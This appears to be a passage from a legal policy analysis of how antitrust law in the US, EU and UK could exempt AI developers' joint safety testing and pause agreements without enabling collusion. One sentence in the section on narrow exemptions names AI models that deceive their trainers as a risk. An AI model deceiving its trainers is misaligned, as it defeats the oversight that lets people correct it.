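The 2015 act fully excuses the conduct it covers, but it covers little. Section 708 can cover much more, but it puts officials in charge. The 1984 Act needs less supervision because companies can still lose in court.

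### Conditions that would keep an AI exemption narrow

An AI exemption modeled on these laws would begin by listing the purposes it covers. Without a list, companies could describe almost any shared inconvenience as a safety problem. But a list requires lawmakers to predict the risks, and in 2015 they had hackers in mind, not models that deceive their trainers. Congress could let an agency add new risks after public notice, though this would give the agency more power.

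Excluding certain topics from the exemption would stop companies from using safety meetings to discuss what a cartel needs to know. The memory makers needed each customer's price and each supplier's sales, while developers testing a model for biological risks need neither. A blanket ban on these topics would still hurt some honest projects, such as sharing computing power, so the 1984 Act's test of whether a venture reasonably requires the information is better for those projects.

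Excluding output limits from the exemption would defeat the purpose of a pacing agreement, so Congress would have to rely on government supervision instead. An official who sees the test results can ask whether they justify a 60-day delay, and can refuse a request for six months. But the government would need staff who understand the models well enough to disagree with the people who built them. Supervision also takes time. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot wait ten days for officials to consult one another before it warns others, which is a good reason to put urgent warnings under a lighter rule and supervise only the delays.

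Publishing the companies' names and the length of a delay would let customers and smaller rivals object. Attackers and foreign competitors would also learn that something was wrong with the newest models. Section 708 allows officials to withhold classified material and trade secrets, and AI developers would probably use that exception often. The Attorney General and the FTC would still have the full transcript, including anything withheld from the public.

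Open membership is meant to stop the leading companies from writing terms that hurt challengers, and Section 708 requires participants to be "reasonably representative" of their industry. But broad membership can also make collusion easier, because it leaves fewer outside firms to undercut the members. Duso and colleagues found the strongest signs of collusion in large networks of direct rivals. Congress could reduce this risk by inviting customers and independent researchers as well as developers, as the chip roadmap's organizers did.

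An expiry date matters most for a pause. The college football limits began as a temporary moratorium and lasted for decades. The trouble with the 2015 act suggests putting the date on each agreement rather than on the whole law, as Section 708 does. A pause would then end unless officials justified it again, but lawyers would not have to wonder every few months whether any protection still existed.

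These conditions apply only within an official arrangement, but a marketing executive could still collude with a rival by telephone. The threat of prison encouraged confessions in the memory case, so Congress would need to keep criminal penalties and treble damages for everything outside the exemption. A company that discovered its partners were using a pause to divide up customers would then have a strong reason to report them before somebody else did.

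Even an honest safety group might harm competition, because leading developers could choose a safeguard they sincerely believed in that was too expensive for challengers. Price exclusions and criminal penalties would not prevent this. Open membership and an official's power to refuse a standard would help, but only if the official were willing to upset the largest companies.

### What an American exemption can and cannot reach

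Agency guidance and letters don't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, but a federal statute can block suits by anyone. All the laws in the table apply to state antitrust claims as well as federal ones. An AI exemption that left out state law would leave developers open to suits by the attorneys general of all fifty states.

A developer that joined a pause could also be liable outside antitrust law. If it had promised a business customer a new model by March and the pause lasted until May, the customer could sue for breach of contract, and an antitrust exemption would not protect the developer. Section 708 gives companies a defense to such claims if emergency action under an approved agreement was the main cause of the breach.

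No American statute binds the European Commission. In 2010 it fined nine memory makers a total of €331 million over the DRAM cartel, though some of them had already paid fines in the United States. Micron again avoided a fine by confessing first. European law can apply to agreements between foreign companies that affect customers in the European Union, and the leading AI developers all have customers there.

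Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which fairly describes a pacing agreement. The EU's 2023 regulation treats joint research more leniently, but its safe harbour stops at a combined market share of 25 percent, which several leading AI developers would probably exceed. Exceeding it would not in itself make their joint testing illegal, but they would have to judge for themselves whether it complied.

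The regulation treats output limits more severely than the 1984 Act does. An agreement that limits output or sales generally loses the regulation's protection entirely, including for any joint testing it covers. Developers operating in both places would therefore have a stronger reason to keep their testing contract separate from any agreement on pace.

AI developers could still defend a pause under Article 101(3), which allows an agreement that meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable, and the companies must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

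This defense is more promising than any that *Professional Engineers* allows in America. The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept that some agreements, such as those to reduce pollution, benefit society as a whole, and they count that benefit if the customers who pay overlap substantially with the people who gain. Nearly all of the AI developers' customers would be among the potential victims of an AI catastrophe. But the Commission wrote this guidance for sustainability agreements and has not applied it to a pause in AI development. The developers would have to prove the benefit with evidence. They would also have to explain why an agreement to pause was indispensable when governments could impose a pause by law, and how competition would survive if every leading company joined.

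Britain has similar rules in its Competition Act 1998 and its own 25 percent exemption for joint research. In October 2023, its competition authority went further than the Commission on agreements to fight climate change, letting companies count benefits to everyone in the country instead of only to their own customers. It has not done the same for agreements on AI safety.

British ministers can also exclude an agreement from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic, and they could use it for an AI pause without a new act of Parliament. The order would protect companies only under British law, so developers that sell worldwide would still need permission in the US and a defense they trusted under EU law.
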